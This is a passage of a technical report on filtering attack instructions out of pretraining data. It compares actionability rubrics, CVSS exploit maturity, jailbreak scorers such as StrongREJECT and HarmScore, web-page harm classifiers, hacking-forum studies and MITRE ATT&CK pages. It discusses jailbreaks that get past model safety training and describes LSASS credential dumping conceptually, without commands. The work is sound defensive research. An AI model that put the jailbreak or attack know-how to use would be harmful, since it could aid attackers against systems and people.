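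A one-point disagreement could reverse that result. Version C mentions that the intruders used a contractor's account, and a second annotator could reasonably call this a prerequisite and give it 1 point. The total would rise from 6 to 7, which changes nothing, but the lowest score would rise from 0 to 1 and the report would be flagged. Annotators will often disagree by one point, so a developer who uses the lowest score needs several opinions on each borderline document.

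Adding the scores causes a worse problem for defensive text. A good security advisory names the exact product and versions affected and lists the access an attacker would need, because defenders use these details to work out whether they are exposed. It could get 3 points for its target, 2 for prerequisites and 1 for mentioning how the attack starts. Its total of 6 would match Version C's even though it contains no commands, so the additive rule would penalise the advisory for being precise.

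The choice depends partly on the reference reader. Suppose an attack requires all four elements, and a reader who lacks one has some chance of working it out independently. Say this chance is 5% per element for a novice and 80% for an expert. With no text at all, the novice almost never succeeds, while the expert succeeds 41% of the time (0.8 to the fourth power). The formula then gives these results:

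| What the text supplies | Actionability for the novice | Actionability for the expert |
|---|---|---|
| All four elements | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Everything except the commands | 0.05 | 0.39 |

Leaving out the commands removes 95% of the actionability for the novice but only about a third for the expert. The lowest of the four scores is therefore a good measure of actionability for a novice, who gets stuck at the first gap, while the total is better for an expert, who can use partial help. A developer worried about both could keep the four scores separate and apply a different rule for each type of reader.

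### Exploit maturity in CVSS

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the security industry's standard severity score for software vulnerabilities, already covers part of actionability. Scores run from 0 to 10. FIRST, an association of incident response teams, owns the system, and its *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains how to apply the current version. Most of the score concerns severity, but one component, exploit maturity, covers what attackers already have available.

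CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity*, from a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, sets out the current levels and the older ones. The older scale had four:

- **Unproven** means that no exploit code exists, or that the exploit is only theoretical.
- **Proof-of-concept** means that code exists but doesn't work in every situation, and a skilled attacker may have to modify it substantially.
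- **Functional** means that the code works in most situations where the vulnerability exists.
- **High** means that the code works every time or spreads by itself, or that an attacker needs no code and the details are widely available.

These levels describe how much work the code leaves for the attacker, so they could supply much of the wording for the rubric's second criterion. In version 3.1, the maturity level directly affected the final score. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* multiplies the base severity score by values for exploit code maturity, the availability of a fix and confidence in the report.

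Version 4.0 replaced the four levels with three, called Unreported, Proof-of-Concept and Attacked. A vulnerability counts as Attacked once someone has reported an attack, successful or not, or once tools that simplify attacks are available. This helps a company decide which flaws to fix first, but the older scale is better for labelling text. Under version 4.0, rough proof-of-concept code would move up a level when someone reported an attack, even though the code had not changed.

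Both scales also describe a vulnerability rather than a document. A news story and a working exploit for the same flaw would get the same level, so a developer can't label a page by looking up the CVSS entry for each CVE number it mentions. But the reasoning behind the metric also applies to documents. The version 4.0 specification, quoted in Docs.rs' *cvss 2.2.0* software library documentation, explains that easy-to-use exploit code or instructions increase the number of potential attackers by including unskilled ones. The formula measures the same effect for a novice.

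FIRST based the ranking of CVSS version 4.0 scores on expert comparisons. Those comparisons are evidence about overall severity, but they don't establish that an exploit's maturity level predicts whether a particular reader could use the code.

### StrongREJECT

Researchers who study jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, had to develop scales for text itself. Many of them counted a jailbreak as successful if the model didn't refuse. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, argued that this exaggerates success, because a jailbroken model often gives an answer that is vague or incoherent. Their scorer is a language model that checks whether the answer is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After converting these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, they calculate:

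> score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Refusal doesn't apply to documents in a training corpus, so their score is the average of the specificity and convincingness ratings. A text that is maximally specific but not at all convincing therefore still scores 0.5.

To test StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues collected answers from four models to 60 forbidden prompts, using 17 jailbreaks. Five people rated how fully jailbroken each answer was, and the median rating was treated as the correct score for 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, StrongREJECT differed from the correct score by 0.077 on average, compared with 0.580 for a simple search for refusal phrases.

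On answers that people rated above zero, StrongREJECT's error was 0.196, barely better than the 0.212 of an earlier prompt that asked GPT-4 how harmful an answer was. Most of StrongREJECT's advantage on the full set therefore comes from recognising worthless answers. It is much less precise at scoring partly useful answers, which matters for filtering because intrusion reports with a command or two in them fall in that range.

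*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), a later paper, compares six scoring methods and finds that StrongREJECT, one of the top two, agrees well with human labels on both of the paper's datasets. The other top method breaks a harmful request into smaller criteria before scoring the answer. These results are encouraging for a rubric with several criteria, although both methods judge answers to a known request.

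The prompt's wording would need work. A version reprinted in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) defines a specificity of 5 only as "very specific" and includes an instruction to choose the higher number when unsure. A filter that copied this instruction would delete more harmless text. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) defines 5 more usefully, as "step-by-step operational detail a bad actor could directly use". Under the prompt in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the scorer ignores whether a topic is alarming and considers whether the text "materially enables the harmful goal", which is close to the formula in plain English.

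None of these prompts covers what the reader could do without the text, however. For StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues deliberately chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. An answer can therefore get full marks while adding almost nothing for a reader who can search the web. This was a sensible precaution for a public benchmark, but it means StrongREJECT measures how much useful detail a text contains. To measure how much the text adds, a developer has to establish separately what the reader could do without it.

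### HarmScore

Chan, Ri and colleagues (2025), in *Speak Easy*, asked which qualities make an answer harmful when used by someone without specialist knowledge. They took 10 harmful question-answer pairs and had GPT-4 rewrite each answer in 16 ways, one for every combination of informativeness, actionability, coherence and conciseness being present or absent. Twenty annotators then judged the 160 results. Informativeness had the largest influence on perceived harm, with a regression coefficient of 0.45, followed by actionability at 0.11. Coherence and conciseness had almost no influence.

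They define actionability as having clear steps, specific action verbs and objects that help a user carry out a harmful action. Informativeness means relevant, meaningful detail, such as explanations of terms. Their HarmScore is zero if the model refuses, and otherwise combines the two:

> HarmScore = √(actionability × informativeness)

This is a geometric mean, so a text that scores zero on either quality gets zero overall. A text that scores 1 on one quality and 0 on the other would get 0.5 under StrongREJECT's averaging rule but 0 under this one. Chan and colleagues chose it because steps without relevant detail can be useless, and detail without steps may not guide anyone to act. If it were applied to the four-part rubric, one point could change the result a lot, as it can when the lowest score is used. Version C would get 0 with no points for prerequisites, but about 0.52 if an annotator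 gave it one point there.

Chan and colleagues produced the two scores by training separate copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of answers in which one answer had the quality being scored and the other did not. They built the pairs from two public datasets of people's preferences between answers, one of them from StackExchange. Models trained this way picked the more actionable answer in 83.5% of test pairs and the more informative one in 95.6%. A developer could similarly use ordinary advice to teach a classifier much of what instructions look like, without first collecting thousands of attack manuals.

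In the final check, 27 graduate students labelled 360 answers to harmful requests. HarmScore's correlation with their labels was 0.726, about the same as the 0.723 for GPT-4o's judgements of whether each jailbreak had succeeded. For cybercrime, HarmScore's correlation was lower than GPT-4o's (0.761 versus 0.870), but each category had only about 60 answers, so the exact gap is uncertain. Chan and colleagues suggest that cybercrime requests often ask a model to produce content rather than explain how to do something.

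A malicious program may be the most actionable text in a corpus, even though it contains no numbered steps or action verbs addressed to the reader. Any definition of actionability based on how instructions look in prose will underrate code, so the rubric has a separate criterion for whether commands run.

Chan and colleagues also split harmful requests into smaller questions that each looked innocent. The individual answers generally scored low on actionability and became fully actionable only when combined. Documents can work the same way. If one page explains how to find a vulnerable server and another supplies the command to exploit it, a classifier that scores each page separately would miss that the two are actionable together.

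### From the rubric to a classifier

Large models can apply a rubric, but running one over trillions of tokens costs too much. Developers of quality filters typically solve this by having a large model label a sample, training a small classifier to imitate the labels, and choosing a threshold. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) did this in *The FineWeb Datasets* to create FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational pages from FineWeb, the web collection that Yu and colleagues later searched for security text.

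Penedo and colleagues first had Llama-3-70B-Instruct score 460,000 random pages from 0 to 5. The prompt, which *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) uses with small changes, adds points one at a time. A page gets its first point for some basic information on an educational topic, its third if it is suitable for teaching and introduces key concepts from a school curriculum, and its fifth if it is outstanding. Penedo and colleagues found that this worked better than asking for a single rating.

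Penedo and colleagues also told the model to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge, because otherwise it might favour highly technical pages such as research paper abstracts. A page's educational value depends on the pupil, so they had to specify one, in effect a reference reader, before the scores measured what they wanted.

Next they trained the small classifier. They took an existing model that turns text into lists of numbers, left it unchanged, and fitted a linear regression on top of it using 410,000 of the labelled pages. They kept the other 50,000 for testing. Running the classifier over all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb took 6,000 hours of computing on H100 chips.

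FineWeb-Edu used a threshold of 3 because it gave the best balance between performance on tests of knowledge and reasoning and performance on other benchmarks. At this threshold, the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 82%. Filtering kept 1.3 trillion tokens, less than 9% of FineWeb. Training a model on this subset instead of unfiltered FineWeb raised its score from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of science questions.

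The 82% measures agreement with Llama, which can be wrong. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) reports that rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia raised their classifier scores in all 26 subject areas. Human annotators using the same prompt scored pages an average of 0.77 points lower than a newer Llama model did. These were the pages whose classifier scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary pages. An actionability classifier could make a similar mistake by learning to treat the style of a manual as a sign of hazard. It would then flag a guide to securing a server and pass an attack retold as a story. Developers can test for this by rewriting texts in another style without changing the commands.

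### Adapting the pipeline to attacks

A random sample would contain too few hazardous pages. In *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o rated random Portuguese web pages for toxicity from 0 to 5 and gave 94% of them a 0. Attack walkthroughs are presumably much rarer than toxic text. If one page in 100,000 were a walkthrough, 460,000 random pages would include about five. A developer would do better to run a topic classifier first, as OpenAI's monitor does, then sample from the pages it selects and add others from sources such as exploit databases. They would still need a separate test set with the natural proportion of hazardous pages to measure precision.

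If a separate classifier scored each security page on each of the four criteria, a developer could try both rules, or change the reference reader, without paying for new labels. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) describes a German version of the FineWeb-Edu pipeline that uses a small model for each of three scores, which measure coherence, information value and educational quality. One of the resulting datasets contains only documents that pass all three thresholds. This works like the lowest-score rule, except that passing means a document is kept.

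Long documents need different treatment. The FineWeb-Edu classifier reads at most 512 tokens, and *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (2026) describes the usual workaround, which is to score a long text in chunks and average the results. Averaging is reasonable for educational value but bad for hazards. If one of an intrusion report's 20 chunks is a complete attack script that scores 5 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25. Using the highest chunk score instead would catch the script and show the developer where it is. It could still miss a walkthrough spread evenly across several chunks, because no single chunk would have all the steps.

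The threshold should depend on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose the classifier outputs a reliable probability that a document is hazardous, and the developer thinks keeping a walkthrough is nine times as bad as losing a harmless report. Then they should flag anything with a probability above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If the two errors were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%. F1 doesn't account for how bad the developer considers each error, so a developer shouldn't copy Penedo and colleagues' threshold or assume that the setting with the best F1 is the right one.

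The size of the classifier may also matter. Souly and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on about 15,000 labelled answers to imitate their StrongREJECT scorer. Its average error was 0.084, compared with 0.077 for the original scorer. The increase is small, but their model is roughly 18 times the size of the FineWeb-Edu classifier.

### Separating tutorials from news

All of this assumes that a small classifier can learn what kind of text a page is, as well as what it is about. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that it can. Its system, WebOrganizer, assigns every web page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. Format covers a page's style, intent and venue. The "Tutorial" format applies only to pages that contain the actual how-to guide. "News Article" means journalism about current events, while "News (Org.)" covers press releases and blog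 posts by companies, agencies and other organisations.

The Harrow Freight texts would probably share a topic but have different formats. Version A is a news article and Version D is a tutorial. Version C would most likely count as organisational news, since security companies tend to publish intrusion reports on their blogs.

Wettig and colleagues used a pipeline similar to FineWeb-Edu's. They had a small Llama model label a million pages, then a very large one label 80,000, and trained a 140-million-parameter classifier on the labels. On pages where the large model was at least 75% confident, the classifier matched its topic label 93.5% of the time and its format label 91.8% of the time. For the hardest format, it matched 80.5% of the time. About a fifth of pages fell below that confidence threshold for format, so accuracy on all pages is presumably lower.

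The topic and format labels were nearly independent. Wettig and colleagues found that their normalised mutual information was about 0.10, on a scale where 0 means one label is no help in predicting the other and 1 means it predicts the other perfectly. When they grouped pages automatically by similarity, the groups matched topics fairly well (0.46) but formats poorly (0.13). A developer who clusters a corpus to find attack instructions will probably find a group about security instead. Wettig and colleagues retrained their underlying text model. FineWeb-Edu left its model unchanged, and these results are a reason to be wary of that method, because an unchanged model may represent topic more clearly than format.

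The low overlap is an average over the whole web, and WebOrganizer has no cybersecurity topic, so its results don't show how well the formats separate within security text. Format is also only a rough guide to actionability. The tutorial label would include guides to locking down a server, and raw exploit code would go under "Documentation", which includes source code. When a page mixes formats, the labelling prompt asks for the most prominent one, so an intrusion report with a complete attack script in its appendix would still be labelled organisational news.

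## How accurately can a classifier tell instructions from description?

The closest test on web pages comes from *Towards Safer Pretraining*, a Microsoft paper by Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025). It uses a prompt to have OpenAI's GPT-4o sort pages before a developer trains a model on them. For each of five kinds of harm, GPT-4o labels a page safe, topical or toxic. A safe page has nothing to do with the harm. A topical page discusses it neutrally, as a news story or a prevention guide would, and a toxic page promotes it or gives instructions for it. Hacking falls under "illegal activities", along with fraud and smuggling.

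To test the prompt, the researchers sampled a million random pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They used a deliberately broad first prompt to narrow these to about 50,000 pages with any connection to the five harms. They then built a test set of 491 pages from these, covering every category and including some unrelated pages. Two specialists, each with over five years' experience of such content, labelled every page independently and then discussed their disagreements.

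The specialists' agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for the agreement that annotators would reach by luck:

> alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the annotators agreed no more than they would by chance. If two people would disagree on 50% of pages by chance and actually disagree on 11.5%, alpha is 1 − 0.115/0.5 = 0.77. Correcting for chance matters when most pages are harmless, because two people who label every page harmless without judging any of them will always agree. An alpha of 0.77 is encouraging, but it covers all five harms together, so it doesn't measure how well the specialists agreed about hacking in particular.

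Against the specialists' labels, GPT-4o with this prompt got the following scores for toxic pages (F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two).

| Type of toxic page | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activities | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Hate and violence | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Sexual content | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| All toxic content | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

The score for illegal activities is based on only 21 toxic pages and 29 topical ones. A recall of 0.77 means the model found about 16 of the 21 toxic pages, but the true recall could plausibly lie between 55% and 89%. When Mendu and colleagues ran the prompt over three million web pages, about a third of the toxic pages on illegal activities concerned hacking. If the test set was similar, only about seven of its 21 toxic pages did.

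The scores also depend on the model. The same prompt got an overall F1 of 0.64 with Google's Gemini 2 Flash and 0.35 with the smaller Gemma 2, because Mendu and colleagues had tuned the prompt for GPT-4o. They also refined it to improve its results on this set of pages, so the GPT-4o scores may be a little too high.

### Pages that only report harm

Mendu and colleagues blame the weak results for hate and violence on "reporting" pages, which recount an incident without justifying or promoting it. One example is a news story that repeats a politician's hateful remark. GPT-4o often misclassified these pages.

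The mistakes carried over to HarmFormer, a smaller classifier with 149 million parameters that Mendu and colleagues built for use on whole corpora. They trained it on about 250,000 pages labelled by GPT-4o. Measured against GPT-4o's labels on other pages, its F1 was 0.85 for toxic content overall and 0.76 for illegal activities. Most of its false positives were reporting pages, which Mendu and colleagues attribute partly to confusion in its training labels.

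The 0.85 measures how well HarmFormer imitates GPT-4o, and the paper reports no results for HarmFormer on the specialists' 491 pages. On a separate set of short, labeled texts published by OpenAI, HarmFormer's F1 was 0.73, compared with 0.80 for the prompt.

An intrusion report is a reporting page about a computer attack. Version C of the Harrow Freight story recounts what the intruders did so that other companies can protect themselves, and a classifier with HarmFormer's weakness might well flag it. The analogy is limited, because Mendu and colleagues describe the problem for hate and violence and for HarmFormer's false positives in general, but don't show that it caused the errors on illegal activities.

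Their labels also separate topical from toxic pages by intent rather than actionability, and their list of topical material on illegal activities includes "ethical hacking tutorials". The label for Version D, the complete walkthrough, would therefore depend on where it appeared. Intent and actionability usually lead to the same label for a news story or a guide to committing fraud. But a developer who used this prompt to remove attack instructions would keep the courses that teach them, even if GPT-4o made no mistakes.

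### Instructions and reports in hacking forums

Researchers who study hacking forums have used labels closer to the distinction between instruction and description. For *Automatically identifying the function and intent of posts in underground forums* (Caines et al., 2018), three annotators labeled 2,200 posts from HackForums, a large English-language forum. They labeled each post's function (such as asking a question, offering a product or teaching a task) and its author's intent (such as positive, negative or aggressive).

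The annotators' agreement was substantial for function but only "fair", in the statistical sense, for intent. Intent was also harder to classify automatically. Caines and colleagues used a short list of handwritten rules, which reached an F1 of 0.825 for function, compared with 0.731 for always guessing the most common label. For intent, the rules scored 0.609 and guessing scored 0.587, so the rules barely helped. These results give some support for labelling what a text does, though "intent" here mostly means the author's attitude to other forum members, not whether the author wanted to attack someone.

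Among the function labels, tutorials were the hardest to classify. They made up only 44 of 6,751 labels (0.7%), even on a hacking forum. Caines and colleagues broke down one classifier's errors and found that it recognised none of the 25 tutorials, labelling 12 as questions, 12 as comments and one as an offer. With so few tutorials in the training data, a classifier loses very little accuracy by never predicting that label.

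Later work had more examples to learn from. Gharibshah, Papalexakis and Faloutsos (2020), in *REST*, collected 1,350 threads from three security forums and sorted them into four classes:

- **Hacks** give detailed instructions for malicious activities.
- **Alerts** report attacks or warn about vulnerabilities.
- **Services** offer or request hacking tools and hacking for hire.
- **Experiences** are personal stories, reviews and articles about security.

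Version D would be a hack, while Versions A and C would probably be alerts. Five annotators labelled every thread, and their agreement on Fleiss's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance, was between 0.68 and 0.95 for hacks and between 0.77 and 0.82 for alerts. People can evidently agree on whether a forum thread gives attack instructions, at least when it is mainly instructions or mainly description. The figures may slightly overstate this agreement, because the annotators had hint words for each class, such as "tutorial" and "steps" for hacks.

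The classifier labeled about 77% of threads correctly on two of the forums, though labeling every thread "services" would have scored 64% on one of them. It labeled 63% correctly on the third, EthicalHackers, whose members are mostly defenders. Annotators' agreement about hacks was also lowest there. Defenders' instructions may be hard to distinguish from attackers', but Gharibshah and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so it isn't clear how often their classifier mistook a hack for an alert.

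They also found that layout helps. Threads with instructions tend to be long and have many line breaks, and adding such features raised accuracy on one forum by an average of 2.4 percentage points across the methods they tried. Layout is easy to measure but unreliable for intrusion reports, which often include long lists of internet addresses and log entries.

*Cream Skimming the Underground* (Moreno-Vera, Nogueira and colleagues, 2023) uses a finer distinction that is close to actionability. It sorts 743 HackForums threads, all of which mention a CVE number, by how far an attack had progressed. "Proof-of-concept" threads include tutorials on building a demonstration and discussions with no sign of real attacks. "Weaponization" threads discuss fully functional or highly mature exploits and provide source code or references. "Exploitation" threads mention, for example, known hacker groups,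 ways to evade antivirus software, and markets for exploits.

| Class to separate from the other two | Accuracy of their best type of classifier |
|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept | 84% to 88% |
| Weaponization | 58% to 69% |
| Exploitation | 98% to 99% |

Results are by far the worst for weaponization, the class a hazard filter would most need to find. The high figures for exploitation are suspect. Experts assigned the labels partly by keyword, so a classifier that counts words could score well by learning those keywords. Moreno-Vera and colleagues also copied threads from the smaller classes to balance the data, apparently before setting some aside for testing, so copies of the same thread could appear in both the training and test sets. Exploitation was the smallest class, with 102 threads, so this would have inflated its scores the most. The researchers also left out 314 threads that fitted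 none of their categories, which a real filter would have to handle, and they give no figure for agreement between the experts.

### Using words and mentioning them

The trouble with reporting pages may come from a more general weakness in telling apart what philosophers call using words and mentioning them. Someone who writes that a vaccine is dangerous uses those words, while someone who writes that this claim is false mentions them. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could tell the difference by pairing hateful or false statements with replies that opposed them.

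GPT-4, the best model tested, mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. On the more practical task of deciding whether a reply was itself hateful or misinformation, it wrongly flagged 9% and 10%, respectively. The two errors were related, since GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies in which it had mistaken mention for use, but only 4.5% of the others.

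GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25% of the replies to misinformation that contained quotation marks and about 10% of those that didn't, even though quotation marks ought to make a mention obvious. Gligorić and colleagues think the error rate was higher because people tend to quote the most severe language verbatim. Intrusion reports likewise include the attackers' exact commands.

Gligorić and colleagues removed many of these errors with a prompt that explained the distinction, gave examples and told GPT-4 to reason step by step. False positives fell from 8.9% to 1.6% on replies to hate speech and from 10.2% to 4.2% on replies to misinformation, while recall of the harmful statements fell by only about two percentage points in each case. GPT-4 is several generations old, so current models may need less help, but OpenAI's 2026 monitor was still wrong about three-quarters of the difficult responses it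 flagged.

A developer could use the same method to stop a classifier from flagging every report that names an attack technique, but extending it to commands would be a mistake. Quoting a hateful sentence to condemn it removes most of the harm, but a quoted command works as well as any other. The prompt would need to tell the classifier to excuse mentions of an attack but still count any code or commands that a reader could run.

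### What current filters wrongly remove

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) gives more recent evidence about false positives, although none of the pretraining filters it covers was built for cybersecurity. The audit tested four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which are models that check a released model's prompts and answers, on Common Crawl sentences that mention gender or regional origin. Two of the filters are word lists, one of slurs and one of sexual terms, and the other two are classifiers for toxic or abusive language.

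Two linguistics students decided whether they would remove each of 500 sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters flagged and 91.3% of those that the guardrails flagged. Their most common reason for keeping a sentence, given for 76 sentences, was that it contained practical information. A classifier used to prepare the Dolma pretraining corpus had flagged one of these, which described how someone examines a wart by scraping off a little skin.

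These percentages aren't error rates for ordinary web text, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed, and the students saw each sentence without its surrounding page. The students gave the same answer as each other 85% of the time, but since they wanted to keep most sentences, chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement. Their kappa was therefore only 0.46, well below the agreement among Gharibshah's annotators on hacks.

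The audit still points to a risk of relying on vocabulary. Two of the three guardrails, both built on large language models, agreed moderately well with the list of sexual terms (a kappa of about 0.5), even though a word list ignores context. A cyber classifier could depend on words such as "exploit" and "payload" in the same way, which would make it a topic classifier again. Testing for this would require pairs of documents that share a vocabulary but differ in whether they give instructions.

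The "practical information" finding also suggests that a filter aimed at instructions could remove harmless ones, such as directions for installing a patch. One sentence in the audit tells users of pirated software to turn off their antivirus and firewall. It is clearly an instruction, and following it would be unwise, but it gives an attacker almost no help.

### How many harmless documents a filter removes

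Even a fairly accurate classifier can remove more harmless documents than hazardous ones when hazardous documents are rare. Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 documents about cybersecurity, 5% of which give attack instructions, and the classifier flags 80% of the hazardous documents and 10% of the harmless ones. Removing every flagged document would remove 40,000 hazardous documents and 95,000 harmless ones. These percentages are assumptions, since nobody seems to have measured them for this task.

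The filter removes 40,000 instructional documents (80% of 50,000) and 95,000 harmless ones (10% of 950,000). Its precision is 40,000 out of 135,000, or about 30%, and 10,000 instructional documents remain in the corpus. A better classifier with the same recall but fewer false positives would change the result considerably:

| Share of harmless documents flagged | Harmless documents removed | Precision |
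|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95,000 | 30% |
| 5% | 47,500 | 46% |
| 2% | 19,000 | 68% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 81% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 98% |

To reach 80% precision, the classifier would have to classify roughly 99% of harmless documents correctly. Raising the threshold would usually lower recall too much. If it reduced the false-positive rate to 1% and recall to 50%, precision would be 72%, and 25,000 instructional documents would remain instead of 10,000.

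The assumed 5% may be too high. If only 1% of the documents gave instructions, the original classifier would remove 8,000 of them along with 99,000 harmless documents, for a precision of about 7%. The proportion of harmless text on related subjects also varies between corpora. In Mendu and colleagues' test set, 42% of the pages connected with illegal activities were toxic. Their prompt labeled 57% of such pages toxic in Common Crawl but only 27% in FineWeb, whose developers had already filtered it for quality. If the prompt finds 16 of every 21 toxic pages and wrongly flags 5 of every 29 harmless pages on the same subject, as its test scores roughly imply, then the same prompt would have a precision in this category of about 86% on Common Crawl and 62% on FineWeb.

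An average false-positive rate can also hide heavy losses in one type of document. Suppose 50,000 of the 950,000 harmless documents are intrusion reports, and the classifier wrongly flags 40% of them but only 8.3% of everything else. The overall rate is still 10%, but the filter has deleted 20,000 intrusion reports. A developer should therefore measure false positives separately for intrusion reports, advisories, course material and ordinary security news. Even these rates would measure only how accurate the labels are, and Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that a classifier's test accuracy did not predict how well filtering worked.

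### What makes cybersecurity text hard

Small differences matter when a document **mixes code with prose**. Replacing the command in Version C with the words "a password-copying tool" would change only a few tokens in a long report, but it would remove the part a reader could run. A classifier that judges a page's general character might give both versions almost the same score. The same command can also appear in an attack script and in a defender's rule for detecting that script, so its presence alone doesn't show what the document is for.

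Forum posts can also contain slang and disguised spelling. Gharibshah and colleagues adapted Google's language model BERT to their task. It was the most accurate method on one forum, at 79%, and the least accurate on another, at 55%. They blame the small amount of training text and the way forum members write. Two of the titles BERT misclassified advertised beginners' guides and used digits in place of many letters.

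A long document can contain a hazardous passage that the classifier never processes. HarmFormer processes at most 1,024 tokens, and doubling the limit from 512 raised its F1 from 0.83 to 0.85. Gharibshah and colleagues used only a thread's title and first post, which was reasonable for forums where most threads have a single post. But intrusion reports often have their technical details in an appendix, and a classifier given only the opening summary of such a report would miss the more hazardous text.

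Using the highest chunk score as the document's score would catch such a passage, but it would add false positives. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 5% of harmless documents with five chunks, 18% of those with 20 and 39% of those with 50. It would therefore wrongly flag long intrusion reports most often, simply because of their length. The developer could use a stricter threshold for long documents, or send the flagged chunk to a larger model that can read the whole report.

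Defensive lab exercises can look exactly like attacks. One might tell students to start a practice server, run PASSWORD-COPYING-COMMAND and then find the traces it leaves in the logs. Mendu and colleagues would label it topical because its purpose is education. Under Moreno-Vera and colleagues' guidelines, it would probably count as proof-of-concept, which covers guides to building tools in a lab. Under the earlier four-part rubric, it would score as high as Version D for its steps and commands, so the result would depend largely on the target. If the practice server runs software made only for teaching, the exercise may be hard to apply elsewhere. If it runs a product that companies still use, the exercise may be as actionable as the walkthrough, in which case a filter would be right to remove it.

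## How much instruction do intrusion reports and ATT&CK procedure examples contain?

ATT&CK's procedure examples contain almost no instructions, though the pages they appear on sometimes do. Intrusion reports vary more. Their narrative summaries would pass most actionability filters, but their technical sections can include enough commands to fail them. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often either source quotes a command, so most of the evidence comes from related counts and individual pages.

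### The parts of an ATT&CK page

MITRE's *OS Credential Dumping* (2020), last modified in May 2026, covers the attack in the Harrow Freight example, which is copying passwords from a Windows computer's memory. After someone logs in, Windows keeps their credentials in the memory of a process called LSASS, and an intruder with administrator rights can copy them. The page has four main parts:

- **The description** explains the technique. It includes complete commands for copying the memory and for extracting passwords from the copy, as well as two paths in the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings.
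- **The procedure examples** list 79 groups, campaigns and pieces of software that have used the technique, mostly in one sentence each.
- **The mitigations** are seven recommendations, such as turning on a Windows feature that protects stored credentials.
- **The detection section** describes suspicious behaviour that defenders can look for in their logs.

These parts score very differently on the four-part rubric. The scores are one reading of the page, and another annotator could differ by a point on some of them.

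| Part of the page | Steps | Commands | Target | Prerequisites | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Typical procedure example | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mitigations | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Detection | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The description scores higher than Version C, the intrusion report passage, which got 6 points. It also mentions the privileges an intruder needs, so it gets at least one point on every criterion, and even the lenient lowest-score rule would flag it. The procedure examples get 2 points, the same as Version B.

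This is a problem for document-level filtering because each procedure example is only part of a page. If the developer removes the page because of its description, that also removes all 79 procedure examples and all seven mitigations. MITRE also publishes the catalogue as a data file, so the developer could restore the procedure examples from there.

Many other descriptions are probably much less detailed. *Cyber-Attack Technique Classification Using Two-Stage Trained Large Language Models* (You and Park, 2024) compared them with sentences from threat reports and found the descriptions more general. One of its examples is just a statement that attackers may try to get a list of the accounts on a system, and any reasonable actionability filter would let it through.

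### Thousands of one-sentence examples

MITRE's October 2026 release notes give counts for the techniques, groups and software in ATT&CK, but not for the procedure examples. Researchers have counted them in earlier versions. *Attackers reveal their arsenal* (2024) found 10,514 in version 12, along with 1,070 citations. *Advancing TTP Analysis* (2024) collected 9,532 for business networks, after leaving out any that contained the name of an ATT&CK tactic. *TechniqueRAG* (Lekssays, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) used roughly 12,000.

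Lekssays and colleagues also found that the examples average about 13 words, which leaves little room for detail beyond the names of the group and the tool.

At that length, the procedure examples total around 160,000 words. An annotator who spent 15 seconds on each could check the whole set in about 50 hours. A developer could therefore review them by hand instead of relying on a classifier, and put the harmless ones on a list of text to keep.

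The 79 examples on the LSASS page give some idea of what such a review would find. An example counts here as quoting a command only if it includes both a program's name and the options or arguments needed to perform the step.

| What the example includes | Number out of 79 |
|---|---|
| A complete command | 0 |
| A registry path | 0 |
| Source code | 0 |
| An argument without the rest of the command | 1 |
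| The name of a programming function that copies memory | 3 |
| A mention of Mimikatz, a well-known password-stealing tool | About 50 |

The last row overlaps with others. Most of the examples add very little to one another, since a reader who knows that one group used Mimikatz gains almost no ability from learning that dozens of others used it or something like it. They do add knowledge about the groups, which helps a defender who wants to know what a particular attacker tends to do.

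This illustration covers only one technique, so it isn't an estimate for the whole catalogue. The LSASS description already gives the commands, so MITRE's editors had little reason to repeat them in the procedure examples. Examples for other techniques may quote more. When a technique consists of running a standard Windows program, like the one that displays network settings, the program's name can be nearly the whole command. Those examples would score higher for executability, but the commands they quote would often be ones that administrators type every day.

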